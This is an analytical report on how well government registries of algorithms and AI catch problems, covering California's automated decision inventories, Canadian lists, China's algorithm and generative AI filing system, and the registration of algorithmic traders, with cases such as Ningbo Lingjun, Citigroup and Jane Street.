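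The inspector general caught a missing filing for a program the public already knew about. FedScoop connects the program to a $300,000 contract that the agency signed in January with the software company Palantir, and in July SBA (2026) issued a press release celebrating the next phase of the work. The agency accepted the recommendation to set up a process for collecting all its uses of AI.

### How California found no high-risk systems

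A California law passed in 2023 requires the state's Department of Technology to list every "high-risk automated decision system" that state agencies use, develop, buy or propose, and to report to the legislature each year. For the first report, the department emailed 204 agencies and received 198 replies. The department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) states that no agency reported any such system.

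The answer surprised people who followed the subject. The corrections department used a program called COMPAS to score prisoners' risk of reoffending. The unemployment office had used Thomson Reuters software to score claims for signs of fraud, and over the Christmas holidays of 2020 it paused benefits for 1.1 million people. About 600,000 of those claims later proved legitimate, according to CalMatters (2025), a California news organisation. Legislative staff had also estimated that assessing the government's consequential algorithms would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which is hard to reconcile with there being none.

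The definition in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 302* (2023) does not obviously permit that answer. The law covers software that agencies use to "assist or replace human discretionary decisions" by producing a "simplified output", such as a score. Because of the word "assist", the law should cover software even when a person makes the final decision. But the decision must also have "a legal or similarly significant effect", and the software must "materially" affect people. The law defines neither term, so an agency could say that its score only tells staff whom to look at more closely and that any significant effect comes later.

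The law's list of examples suggests a second possible reason for answering no. It names housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice, but not unemployment benefits. The word "including" before the list suggests that other fields count too, but an official could have read the list as complete. The corrections department could not use that argument, because criminal justice is on the list. These are possible readings of the law, not the agencies' stated reasons, since agencies did not have to explain a negative answer.

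Jonathan Porat, California's chief technology officer, explained to CalMatters that agencies had to interpret the law themselves. He said his department might know that an agency had a contract for a system, but not whether or how the agency used it. Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, who research technology and civil rights, later requested the underlying records. They recount in CalMatters' *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use* (2026) that they received one spreadsheet with the heading "Is ADS used" (ADS stands for automated decision system) and a "no" for every agency. The law does not penalize agencies for wrong answers.

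### California's correction

The second report, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (June 2026), lists six high-risk systems in use, one in development and one that a state university campus had tried and dropped. The corrections department uses three of the six, including COMPAS. The others are the unemployment office's fraud software and two programs that California State University uses to detect exam cheating and AI-written essays. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that some of the systems had been in use for years, and COMPAS for at least a decade.

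The entries contain information that matters to the people affected. One of the corrections department's programs scores people from 1 to 5 based on their criminal record, age and sex, and a score of 5 excludes them from the state's community re-entry programs. That is hard to call anything but a significant effect. The department cannot change an automated score, so anyone who wants to appeal has to go to the county that reported the criminal record. In the entry for its essay checker, the university acknowledges that outside studies found false accusations, especially against non-native English speakers.

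The clearest gain concerns the unemployment office. In 2025 it refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used the Thomson Reuters software, saying the answer might help criminals. A year later it listed the software as in use. Reporters had known about the system since the pauses of 2020, but the filing confirmed that it was still running. That counts as a catch, and it also corrected a false negative from the year before.

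The department said it found more systems because it had examined the replies more thoroughly and met with agencies, but that explains only part of the change. It said the meetings were with agencies that had already reported a high-risk system, so they could lead agencies to withdraw entries but were unlikely to uncover a system at an agency that had answered no. Six agencies withdrew seven systems in total, and most of their reasons look sound. For example, the transport department's two tools support general research on traffic, and a science museum had switched off the AI features of its cameras. Agencies could also send in late additions. Public criticism of the first report may have done as much as the new procedure to make the four reporting agencies reconsider, although none of them has said so.

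The correction is probably still incomplete. Copeland and Glaberson name two systems that the state did not list. One has led to cuts in home care for disabled people, and the other predicts the health risks of people on Medi-Cal, the state's public health insurance. KPBS also notes that several chatbots are missing, including Poppy, an assistant for state employees, but a tool for drafting documents may well fall outside the definition.

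None of the eight entries records a system that an agency stopped because of the inventory. The university ended its trial of a chatbot for screening job applications in October 2025 and gave no reason. Copeland and Glaberson conclude that such transparency laws fail and make automated decisions seem normal by building a bureaucracy around them. The first report supports their view. The second report suggests that a false answer can at least become embarrassing enough to correct if someone outside the government already knows it is false.

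### Three Canadian lists

Canada has three lists of its federal government's AI, and they differ greatly in length. A Treasury Board directive requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support decisions that affect people's rights or interests. The directive took effect in April 2019, and departments have had to comply since April 2020. The assessment is a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four risk levels, and departments must publish the result. They have published only a few dozen. The federal AI register opened in November 2025 with more than 400 systems. Researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University had already compiled a list of about 300 automated tools from sources such as news reports, parliamentary papers and freedom-of-information requests.

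Departments did not have to assess every system in the register, so they may have assessed more than a tenth of those they should have. The register includes software for translation or internal research, which needs no assessment because it makes no decisions about people. The directive also exempted systems still being tested and those that departments had bought or built before April 2020. The researchers' list includes tools that departments had tried and abandoned, which do not belong in a register of current systems.

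The lists are more useful for checking individual systems. If a program on the register helps decide visa applications but has no published assessment, someone can ask the department why. They can also ask why a tool on the researchers' list is missing from the register. A capture–recapture estimate would be less reliable, even after someone matched the entries and removed those outside the common scope. The government compiled the first version of its register partly from documents that were already public, and the researchers relied on similar material. That overlap in sources would make the register look more complete than it is.

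## What has China's algorithm registry caught?

China's registry mainly covers companies' products, not software that public bodies run for themselves. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, keeps the registry and can hold a product back from the public. It also controls what people may publish online. Companies have filed algorithms after launch since 2022 and generative AI products before launch since 2023. Officials test the generative AI products as part of the filing. The publicly known catches are mostly services that skipped the procedure. Officials keep the faults they find during testing secret, and there may be many more of those.

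### Algorithm filing

The older track began with rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide by three lawyers at the firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026), the rules cover software that generates, personalises or ranks content, filters search results, or makes scheduling decisions. Companies may not use such software to charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits, and they must let users switch off personalised recommendations.

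Only services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilisation capabilities" have to file. Within ten working days of starting the service, the company must submit its name, the type of algorithm, where it uses the algorithm, a security self-assessment report, and the text it proposes to publish. In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates text, sound or images, extended the duty to both companies that offer a service and those that supply the technology. Baidu therefore has one filing for the consumer version of its ERNIE model and another for the version it sells to businesses.

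Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, inferred what the CAC receives from screenshots in the registry's user manual. A company must name every dataset it used to train the algorithm, give the source of each, state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information, and upload its security self-assessment as a PDF. Other parts of the form cover the algorithm's "strategy" and its risks, but the manual doesn't show those pages. Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies give officials direct access to the algorithm or hand over its source code, which some observers had assumed the government would get.

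The public gets much less. The CAC released the first thirty entries in August 2022, and most filled a single page. Weibo, a social media company, explained that it ranks trending searches by adding up how much people search for, discuss and share a topic, then multiplying the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du point out that someone who had never seen the algorithm could have guessed this. Readers could not use an entry like that to find a defect in the algorithm.

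The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) may not have found many problems either. Sheehan and Du cite a report that employees of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to officials in a meeting. Sheehan and Du still see some value in the registry, because officials who know roughly what exists can work out what to ask for next. Lawyers interviewed in 2024 for Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* described algorithm filing as fairly easy and largely a formality.

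### Generative AI filing

The second track rests on the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued in July 2023 with six other bodies, including the police ministry. The text of the Measures adds almost nothing to existing requirements. Article 17 tells providers to carry out a security assessment and to file their algorithms under the 2022 rules, but the CAC built a separate and much stricter procedure. One lawyer told Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later".

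A company normally completes the algorithm filing before it starts. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about what happens next, with some saying that the company applies and others that it waits for the CAC to ask. The company then submits five documents:

- a report assessing the model's security
- the agreement that users will have to accept
- the rules its staff followed when labelling training data
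- a list of keywords that the service blocks
- a set of questions for testing the model

The company also opens test accounts for the provincial office of the CAC, whose staff question the model before the public can use it. Some lawyers said the CAC pays outside agencies to do this. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company adjusts the model and the testers try again, sometimes for several rounds. Once the CAC accepts the filing, it publishes the service's name and a filing number, but not the five documents or the test results.

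If a company builds an app on someone else's model, and that model has been through generative AI filing, the company only has to register the app with the local office. Official notices list these apps separately, as "registered" rather than "filed".

Generative products still need both an algorithm filing with the central CAC and a generative AI filing with its provincial office, while products without generative features need only the algorithm filing (Yin, Deng and colleagues 2026, *Cybersecurity 2026*).

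### Registration or licensing?

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy describe the system in nearly opposite terms. Angela Zhang, whom Bit Wise quotes, says lawyers have observed that many AI firms now merely register their security assessments with local CAC offices "instead of obtaining a license before launching public services". Matt Sheehan, co-author of the 2022 study, writes that regulators came to treat registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

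The deadline for filing an algorithm falls after the service has started, so algorithm filing is not licensing. Generative AI filing does work like a licence, because officials get access before launch and a public service cannot lawfully open until they accept it. The only apparent difference from licensing is that nobody formally fails. A company whose model falls short changes it and tries again, but it can repeat this for a long time, and its product stays offline meanwhile, just as it would after a refusal.

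The police ministry has since described the procedure in Sheehan's terms. Its cybersecurity bureau called filing a procedure for admission, not a proof of safety, in a statement carried by 每日经济新闻's news report of 6 December, *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026).

Zhang's description fits algorithm filing and may also fit app registration, although the Beijing office describes registered apps as "allowed to go online", according to *China TMT*, a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird. That wording suggests permission, but getting it may only take a check of the paperwork. The sources do not describe officials testing these apps the way they test the underlying models.

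Sheehan's reading is therefore the better one for chatbots and other public products whose makers supply their own model. But the evidence on how strict the tests are is getting old. Bit Wise spoke to the lawyers between April and June 2024, and found that they contradicted each other on some points and that the procedure kept changing. One said the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering thorough reviews only for high-risk models. In August 2024 the head of the CAC promised to streamline the process and reduce its cost to companies.

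### How many services have filed?

The CAC has accepted far more filings since then.

| Date | Generative AI services filed | Apps and functions registered |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | not given |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 30 June 2025 | 439 | 233 |
| 1 November 2025 | 611 | 306 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

These figures are all running totals from CAC announcements. The August 2024 figure is from Bit Wise, the mid-2025 figures are from MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025), and the November 2025 figures are from Bird & Bird. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025 and the year's additions, 446 services and 330 apps. The row for the end of 2024 is those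 totals minus the additions. The August 2026 row is from 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the latest row is from the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

In the first ten months of 2026 the CAC accepted 497 services, or about 50 a month, compared with 37 a month in 2025. App registrations rose faster, from about 28 a month to 52, and local offices registered 224 apps in September and October alone. The totals don't show whether companies launched more products, started to obey the rules because of a national campaign against unfiled services that began in April, or got through reviews more quickly.

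They also cannot show how often the CAC turns a model down, because it publishes only acceptances. It accepted 133 services in September and October 2026, and the announcement would be the same whether it had finished reviewing 140 and held back 5 per cent or reviewed 400 and held back two thirds. Even a known rejection rate would be hard to interpret, since a model that officials send back one month may be on the list the next. It would be more informative to know how many companies applied, how many rounds of testing they went through and how many gave up.

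In a May 2024 estimate, the Chinese technology news site 36kr counted 305 models in the country, of which about 45 per cent had filed successfully. The rest had not necessarily been rejected, according to Bit Wise, because academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them. Without those 60, the share that had filed could be as high as 56 per cent. Some of the remaining models may have been for business customers only, and others may still have been in testing.

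### Services that skipped the procedure

Regulators have publicised a few cases of people offering generative AI without completing the procedure. In 2024 the CAC punished several website operators for giving people in mainland China unauthorised access to generative AI services such as ChatGPT, according to Tech Edition, a technology news site. These operators had little to gain by applying, because a Chinese reseller was very unlikely to get ChatGPT through tests of whether a model avoids forbidden topics.

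According to Bird & Bird, the Shanghai office in 2025 revisited 26 generative AI websites that it had earlier told to remove certain functions. It penalised three that had refused to make corrections, which was the first time it had used the Interim Measures to punish anyone. Five other sites, whose problems were new to the office, avoided a penalty by removing the functions. Their problems included a missing security assessment and a feature that ghost-wrote academic papers. Officials then advised them on how to file.

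Two more cases are in 新华网's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026), a list of ten enforcement cases that the CAC released in September 2026. A company in Jiangsu province ran two websites as an "API transfer station", passing users' questions to several companies' models. A company in Sichuan ran a chat and image-generation program inside WeChat.

| Case | Fault | Legal ground | Consequence | How officials found it |
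|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT resellers, 2024 | Access to unregistered models | 2023 generative AI rules | Punished and publicly named | Not stated |
| Three Shanghai websites, 2025 | Refused to correct earlier faults | Interim Measures | Penalties, details not given | Follow-up inspection |
| Five Shanghai websites, 2025 | Faults such as no security assessment or ghost-writing papers | Not stated | No penalty, functions removed | Not stated |
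| Jiangsu company, 2026 | No security assessment | Interim Measures and security assessment rules | Warning, order to correct, action against the staff responsible | Regulator's check |
| Sichuan company, 2026 | No security assessment, no labels on AI content | Deep synthesis, labelling and security assessment rules | Program taken offline | Regulator's check |

The CAC accused the Jiangsu and Sichuan companies of skipping the security assessment and did not mention a missing filing. The assessment is one of the documents in a generative AI filing, so the companies probably had not filed either. All of these cases except the ghost-writing ones can reasonably count as catches of a missing filing or a missing part of one, since there would have been nothing to find without the duty to file. No official discovered the problem in these cases by reading a filing.

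The penalties look mild. The Jiangsu company received a warning, whereas six of the other nine companies and institutions on the same list were fined, for faults such as a weak website password or sending customers' data abroad. A Shanghai company that passed off its WeChat service as the official Chinese version of ChatGPT was also punished more heavily than the company that only failed to have its service assessed. The market regulator fined it 62,692.70 yuan, about $9,000, according to Sia.az's *China fines firms for fake ChatGPT and DeepSeek services*. That fine was for unfair competition, so the case is not evidence that the filing rules work.

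Some other cases are reported too vaguely to classify. Officials in Shanghai had app stores remove 54 apps that used generative AI "in violation", but Bird & Bird do not specify the violation. MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations* reports penalties for four providers under the generative AI rules and the Cybersecurity Law, but does not link them to missing filings. MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025) describes a chat site that Chongqing officials punished in December 2025. The site had produced forbidden material, and its operator had no proper system for moderating content. Officials found a defect in this case, but there is no sign that a filing helped them find it.

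### Why campaign totals are a poor guide

The CAC also runs national campaigns against the misuse of AI, which produce far larger numbers. China Daily (2025) describes a three-month campaign that first targeted illegal AI applications and poor labelling, then impersonation, rumours and pornography. In the early weeks, Shanghai removed about 2,700 AI agents and more than 820,000 posts. Its six targets included unregistered services, tools that undress people in photographs, and software that clones faces or voices without permission, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025).

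The first phase of the 2026 campaign listed unfiled models as its first target, followed by weak moderation, poisoned training data and missing labels. By early July officials had acted against more than 14,000 AI websites, apps and agents, according to 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The CAC has not said how many of them lacked a filing. One in ten would be about 1,400, not far below the 1,843 services and apps on the official lists at the end of August. But there could also be very few, because many of the products may have been small agents on platforms that had filed. The total for the second phase should not count towards the registry, because it concerns fake news, violence, impersonation and harm to minors. That total includes 5.6 million posts and 2,400 apps, according to OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026). The punishment of three platforms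 in April 2026, reported in Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026), should not count either, because it was over labels on AI content.

The campaign shows more about how violations are detected. The CAC opened a channel for tip-offs from the public. Beijing's office combined tip-offs with patrols, technical screening and checks by the platforms themselves. Huawei began checking whether generative AI apps in its app store had completed their filings and labelled their output.

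The Huawei check uses the registry more directly than anything else in the enforcement record. A store can ask a developer for a filing number, compare it with the public list and refuse the app if there is no match, without involving an inspector. Users can also check a number, because the CAC tells apps already in service to display the name and number of the model they use. But an app that has never registered can truthfully display the number of the filed model it runs on, and anyone who finds that number on the list may conclude that the app is registered too.

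### What the tests look for

The CAC does not publish what it tests before launch. Everyone in the industry whom Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content security comes first, which in China includes avoiding politically forbidden subjects. The Interim Measures require chatbots to express "core socialist values", and two of the five documents in a filing, the blocked keywords and the test questions, are suited to checking this.

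Whenever officials send a model back for changes, the filing requirement has led them to catch a defect by their own standard. With more than 1,200 accepted services and sometimes several rounds of testing, these catches could easily outnumber all the published cases against unregistered services. Outsiders cannot count them or judge whether the defects mattered. A chatbot could fail for explaining how to make a bomb, but also for discussing a banned historical event, which would not worry a safety regulator elsewhere.

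It is also unknown whether the testers look for the dangers that concern people who study the most capable models. The published descriptions do not mention tests of whether a model can help develop a biological weapon, break into computer networks or deceive the people overseeing it. In 2022 Sheehan and Du thought the security self-assessment might cover misuse and attacks on the model, but they could not see its contents. Bit Wise says the power to block a launch could be useful against such risks. That would require the CAC to have tests for them and people who can interpret the results.

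In 2026, the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau had its local branches inspect AI models and services that had already filed or registered. 每日经济新闻 reports that most operators still focused their protective work on making the model "say fewer wrong things". They lacked controls they could demonstrate to an inspector over the model's output, data flows and usage. Some had bought security equipment and left it idle, or had written rules that nobody followed, which the bureau called the most common false appearance of compliance.

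The registry probably contributed to these discoveries, because the police chose their targets from services that had filed or registered. They could have found Alibaba or Baidu without a list, but they could hardly have found hundreds of small firms. The bureau did not name the operators or say how many faults it found, so the scale of these discoveries is also unknown. The result also fits what the lawyers said about the tests. Companies had prepared to be tested on forbidden content and were unprepared when inspectors asked about other things. Inspectors can easily check a list of blocked words from a test account, but to check a rule about who may see users' data, they have to visit the company and ask for records.

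### How companies stay outside

A company can legally avoid the stricter track by selling only to other businesses, since generative AI filing is meant for services open to the public. Bit Wise predicted that the difference in cost would push some firms towards business customers. However, people in the industry said that officials interpret "public-facing" broadly and have sometimes included products meant only for companies. A business product may still need an algorithm filing, as Baidu's did.

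A company can also launch its product abroad while it waits for an answer at home. The Chinese public is then no worse protected, but people elsewhere may use a version that the CAC has not accepted and that has no entry in the Chinese registry. Bit Wise expects companies to take this route, but the evidence does not include a count of those that have.

Chinese officials worry most visibly about unfiled services built on filed models. The police bureau reminded companies that a model maker's filing does not exempt those who build on the model. Anyone who offers an app to the public is a service provider and must complete their own registration and security assessment. Developers had probably been relying on their supplier's filing number, since the bureau would otherwise have had little reason to issue the reminder. The Jiangsu transfer station shows how cheaply someone can set up such a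 service, because a website that forwards questions needs no model of its own.

It is hard to tell from the 955 registered apps how complete the registry is, because the number of apps in China that call a filed model and serve the public could be a little above 955 or many times greater. The model companies know who buys access from them, so a regulator could compare their customer lists with the list of registered apps. Epidemiologists use a second list in much the same way to estimate unreported deaths. Neither the CAC's announcements nor the campaign reports mention such a comparison.

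### A census for outsiders

Analysts abroad have used the registry to study China's AI industry, a use that has little to do with enforcement. *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, by Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, combined the CAC's records of generative AI into one spreadsheet. As of April 2025 it had 3,739 entries, of which 3,234 were deep synthesis algorithms and 505 came from the newer generative AI lists. The entries belonged to about 2,000 companies. Alibaba had 66 and DeepSeek, whose model had surprised the industry that winter, had three. About 22 per cent of the entries came from organisations with ties to the state, and 0.5 per cent came from 13 foreign multinationals.

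Through the spreadsheet, foreign readers have learned of obscure products such as a geological model from the oil company PetroChina and an airline model from a firm under the civil aviation authority. These are catches of unknown systems only in a loose sense, because most of the products were already available to the public in China and some owners had advertised them.

Trivium acknowledges some of the problems with using the data as a census. It used DeepSeek's model to sort the entries by industry and checked 500 of them by hand. It identified state ties through bulk searches of official databases, and counted even small holdings by state funds as state ties. It also warned that a few duplicates might make the total slightly too high.

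The two lists probably share more than a few entries, because a public chatbot normally needs both an algorithm filing and a generative AI filing. Trivium's examples include PengCheng Mind, a state laboratory's model that appears under two numbers. If all 505 newer entries also had an algorithm filing, there would be at most 3,234 distinct tools, and fewer if companies like Baidu filed the same model twice as algorithms.

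Almost a third of the 505 entries that the spreadsheet labels as generative AI services and large language models seem to be apps built on another company's model. According to the CAC's figures in MLex, 439 services had filed and 233 apps had registered by the end of June 2025, including 93 services and 74 apps since the start of April. Subtracting those additions leaves 346 services and 159 apps at the end of March, which add up to exactly 505.

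These details get lost when others reuse the numbers. Gradient Flow's newsletter article *Inside China's AI Registry* reports that more than half of the registered tools are foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers use to build other products. Trivium had put 54 per cent of the entries in two broad categories, multimedia and general-purpose AI, which also include face-swapping, voice-changing and noise-reduction tools. Trivium also suspected that most of the 971 entries with "large model" in their names were lightly adapted copies of models such as DeepSeek's, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama.

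Chinese officials also use the lists to show how well their AI industry is doing. In January 2026 the Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) celebrated that the city had more than 200 filed models, 30 per cent of the national total. A city that measures its AI industry by accepted filings has a reason to want more of them, while the CAC's office in the same city is supposed to send weak models back. This could create a conflict of interest, though none has been documented. Figures on how many models each office sends back would help settle the question.

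## What has registering algorithmic traders caught?

Exchanges record the time, price and quantity of every order they receive, so financial regulators can see what an algorithm did without relying on its owner's description. The CAC and the Dutch auditors have no such record. Yet in the best-documented cases, regulators learned of the problem from the market itself or from the press, and filings mainly helped to establish which companies were behind the orders.

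In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides on orders with little or no human involvement. The EU's main law on securities markets, MiFID II, defines it more broadly, as trading in which an algorithm determines any aspect of an order beyond where to send it and how to process the completed trade (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on algorithmic trading*, 2026). A bank whose software splits a client's large order into small pieces is therefore an algorithmic trader, even if a person decided to sell.

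### Who has to provide what

Regulators collect each algorithmic trading firm's identity, a description of its strategy and controls, a label on each order, and the order data.

The least demanding requirement is that traders identify themselves. Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act of 2013 required very fast traders to get a licence even if they traded only with their own money. MiFID II, which has applied since January 2018, requires algorithmic traders to notify their national regulator and the exchanges they use. Japan has registered "high-speed traders" since 2018. Its Financial Services Agency had 52 on the list at the end of June 2024 and had taken no administrative action against any of them since July 2023. In the United States, people at brokerage firms who are mainly responsible for designing trading algorithms, or for changing them significantly, have had to pass an exam and register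 with FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, since 2017. FINRA then knows whom to question about an algorithm, but it does not learn from the registration how the algorithm works.

Describing strategies and controls takes more work. Under MiFID II, a firm must assess its own controls every year, and the regulator can demand details of its strategies and trading limits. China requires a report before trading starts. Article 21 of its futures law, quoted in the securities regulator's note on draft futures rules, imposes that duty and bans disturbing the exchange's systems or normal trading. Under stock market rules that took effect on 8 October 2024, high-frequency traders must also report where their servers are, how they tested their systems and what they will do if something fails. The futures exchanges have followed, and according to the Shanghai Futures Exchange's *Notice on Program Trading*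 (2025), brokers there file their clients' information through a central system, with a transition period for traders already active before 9 October 2025. None of these Chinese reports go through the CAC's algorithm registry.

Labels connect an order to a particular algorithm. Germany's 2013 law introduced them, and MiFID II extended them to the whole EU. Firms there must identify both the algorithm that decided to trade and the one that carried out the decision. Under India's 2025 rules for retail investors' algorithms, an exchange assigns each approved algorithm an identifier that accompanies its orders.

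Order data exist whether or not traders register, and they can be a better source than a register for simple statistics. Japan has a register of high-speed traders, but the Financial Services Agency's *Trends in High-Speed Trading* (2024) takes its figures from the Tokyo and Osaka exchanges, including data on all 4,371 stocks then listed in Tokyo.

### China's count of algorithmic traders

China requires traders to report accounts that use algorithms to trade shares, and by the end of 2023 they had reported 119,000, according to China Securities Journal (2024). Of these, 25,000 met the official screening criteria for program trading. Those accounts held shares worth 3.6 trillion yuan, or 5.4 per cent of the value of all tradable shares, while program trading made up about 30 per cent of turnover. The regulator also learned that a few large firms dominate the business and that the main users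 are private quantitative funds, foreign investors and brokers trading for themselves.

That is useful to someone writing rules for these traders, but it is a catch only in a loose sense. The exchanges could already see the trades, and they learned more from the reports about who was making them. Nearly four in five of the reported accounts did not meet the criteria, perhaps because brokers reported anything that might count. The total also doesn't show how many traders should have reported but didn't.

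An exchange is unusually well placed to find algorithmic traders that haven't reported. An account that places hundreds of orders a second is not run by hand, so the exchange can pick out such accounts from its own data and check whether each one has a report. China's criteria for high-frequency trading make this fairly easy, since one of them, according to an article reposted by the brokerage Webull, is 20,000 or more orders and cancellations from one account in a day. The exchange could then use the order data as the second list in a capture–recapture estimate, or as a nearly full count of the fastest traders. No exchange appears to have published such a comparison.

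### Ningbo Lingjun sells in the first minute

Ningbo Lingjun Investment Management is a Chinese hedge fund manager that trades by algorithm. On 19 February 2024, its accounts sold shares worth 1.372 billion yuan in the first 42 seconds of trading in Shenzhen, while the local index was falling rapidly. The Shenzhen Stock Exchange (2024) noticed the sales while monitoring trading. Lingjun sold another 1.195 billion yuan of shares in Shanghai in the first minute. The main index there fell from 2,886.59 to 2,868.07 in that minute, or about 0.6 per cent, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's decision on the case.

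Both exchanges barred Lingjun's accounts from trading from 20 to 22 February, and Shenzhen began proceedings for a public censure. The sales came to about 2.57 billion yuan ($360 million). Lingjun apologised. *China hedge fund apologises after trading ban* (Li, 2024) described the penalty as the first known case under the securities regulator's new head, Wu Qing, whose task was to restore confidence after a long fall in share prices. The timing may partly explain why the penalty was so severe. The exchanges showed that the index fell while Lingjun was selling, but they published no estimate of how much of the fall it had caused.

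The Shenzhen exchange had already sent the firm written warnings about abnormal trading that year, so it knew whose accounts these were. Both exchanges based their penalties on the rules against abnormal trading, and neither mentioned a program-trading report in its notice. A report could have helped them connect the accounts to the firm, but they would almost certainly have found the sales just as soon without one. The exchanges caught the firm through market monitoring, and there is no sign that the reporting duty helped.

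Two months later, the Chinese exchanges started a trial of four indicators for spotting abnormal program trading in their order data.

### Citigroup's mistaken order

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion and let the rest through to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order. Prices fell sharply, especially in the Nordic countries. Citigroup acknowledged the same day that one of its traders had made an error.

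Anyone watching share prices could see that something had gone wrong, so regulators did not need a filing to discover the Citigroup incident. Citigroup was also already a known trader. The important fault was in its controls, which let the trader dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all of it. A notification that a bank trades by algorithm does not reveal such a weakness, and a self-assessment reveals it only if someone at the bank has noticed it. The two British regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million in May 2024, after a settlement that closed the British case.

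The crash also had consequences for other firms. Linklaters' *ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* says the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) followed it in 2024 with a coordinated review of pre-trade controls, the automatic checks that should stop an absurd order before it reaches an exchange. This review came after a visible accident, although annual self-assessments are supposed to make firms examine their controls first.

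### Jane Street and the Indian index

The largest case, against the US trading firm Jane Street, is still undecided. Jane Street made about 365 billion rupees in profit in India between January 2023 and March 2025. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) alleges that it made some of this by manipulating share indices, and set out its evidence in an interim order (National Stock Exchange of India, *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street*, 2025).

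The alleged scheme depends on the market for index options being much larger than the market for the shares in the index. An index option is a bet on the level of a share index on the day the option expires. On 17 January 2024, turnover in options on the Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares, was 353 times the turnover in the shares, after SEBI converted the options into the equivalent amount of shares. A trader who spends heavily on the shares can therefore move the index and earn much more from the options.

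According to SEBI, for example, Jane Street sold about 28 billion rupees' worth of bank shares and related futures, which are contracts to trade later at a set price, in the last hour of trading on 10 July 2024. By the close, its options stood to gain as much from a fall in the index as a direct bet of 442 billion rupees against those shares, nearly sixteen times what it had sold. SEBI provisionally concluded that the sales were meant to push the index down.

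SEBI's chronology of the case begins in April 2024, when newspapers reported on a lawsuit in which Jane Street accused another firm, Millennium, of using Jane Street's secret strategy for Indian options. SEBI looked into the trades, and in July it asked the exchange to examine them too. Jane Street explained its trades to SEBI in writing in August, and the exchange reported back in November. In December, SEBI noticed unusual volatility on days when options expired and saw that a few traders were running by far the largest risks. It set up a team to study this further.

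On SEBI's instructions, the exchange sent Jane Street a warning letter on 6 February 2025, telling it to stop the suspect pattern of trading, avoid very large positions and report every day. According to SEBI's order, the firm carried on. Over 81 minutes on the afternoon of 15 May, it made a quarter of all purchases of futures on another index, the Nifty, while holding options that would gain from a rise.

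A whistleblower may also have contributed. Legal60's *SAT deliberates on SEBI versus Jane Street case* identifies Mayank Bansal as one, and Jane Street has asked for SEBI's correspondence with him.

Filings did help with one part of the investigation, which was linking the four Jane Street companies that traded in India. SEBI first connected them through the internet domain, janestreet.com, that they had given when they opened their trading accounts. It confirmed the links from a company's audited accounts and a disclosure to FINRA in the United States. The links mattered because the companies' results looked different when viewed separately. One bore nearly all the group's losses on shares, and another earned almost three quarters of its profits on index options.

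These documents were ordinary company-ownership and account-opening paperwork, not registrations of algorithms. They did not alert anyone to the case, and they made it only a little easier to assemble, because Jane Street itself answered SEBI's questions on behalf of the group's companies in August 2024.

On 3 July 2025, SEBI barred the four companies from the market and ordered them to set aside 48.4 billion rupees (about $565 million), its estimate of the unlawful gains. The trading ban ended once they had put the money in escrow (SEBI, *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order*, 2025). Jane Street denies manipulation and has appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal, where it is seeking more of SEBI's records. In October 2026, SEBI told the tribunal that the firm wanted an "absurd" amount of data (VCCircle, *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data*, 2026).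 On 21 October, the tribunal reserved its decision on the records, and SEBI said it was still investigating (Business Standard, *Jane Street appeal*, 2026). There has been no final finding that Jane Street broke the law.

### Few visible penalties for failing to register

None of these firms was disciplined for failing to register. Penalties for that are hard to find. The closest candidate is a September 2026 settlement with the broker Instinet, which the US exchange operator Cboe lists under its rules on registration and supervision. The list does not show which employees were involved, so the case may not involve people who design algorithms.

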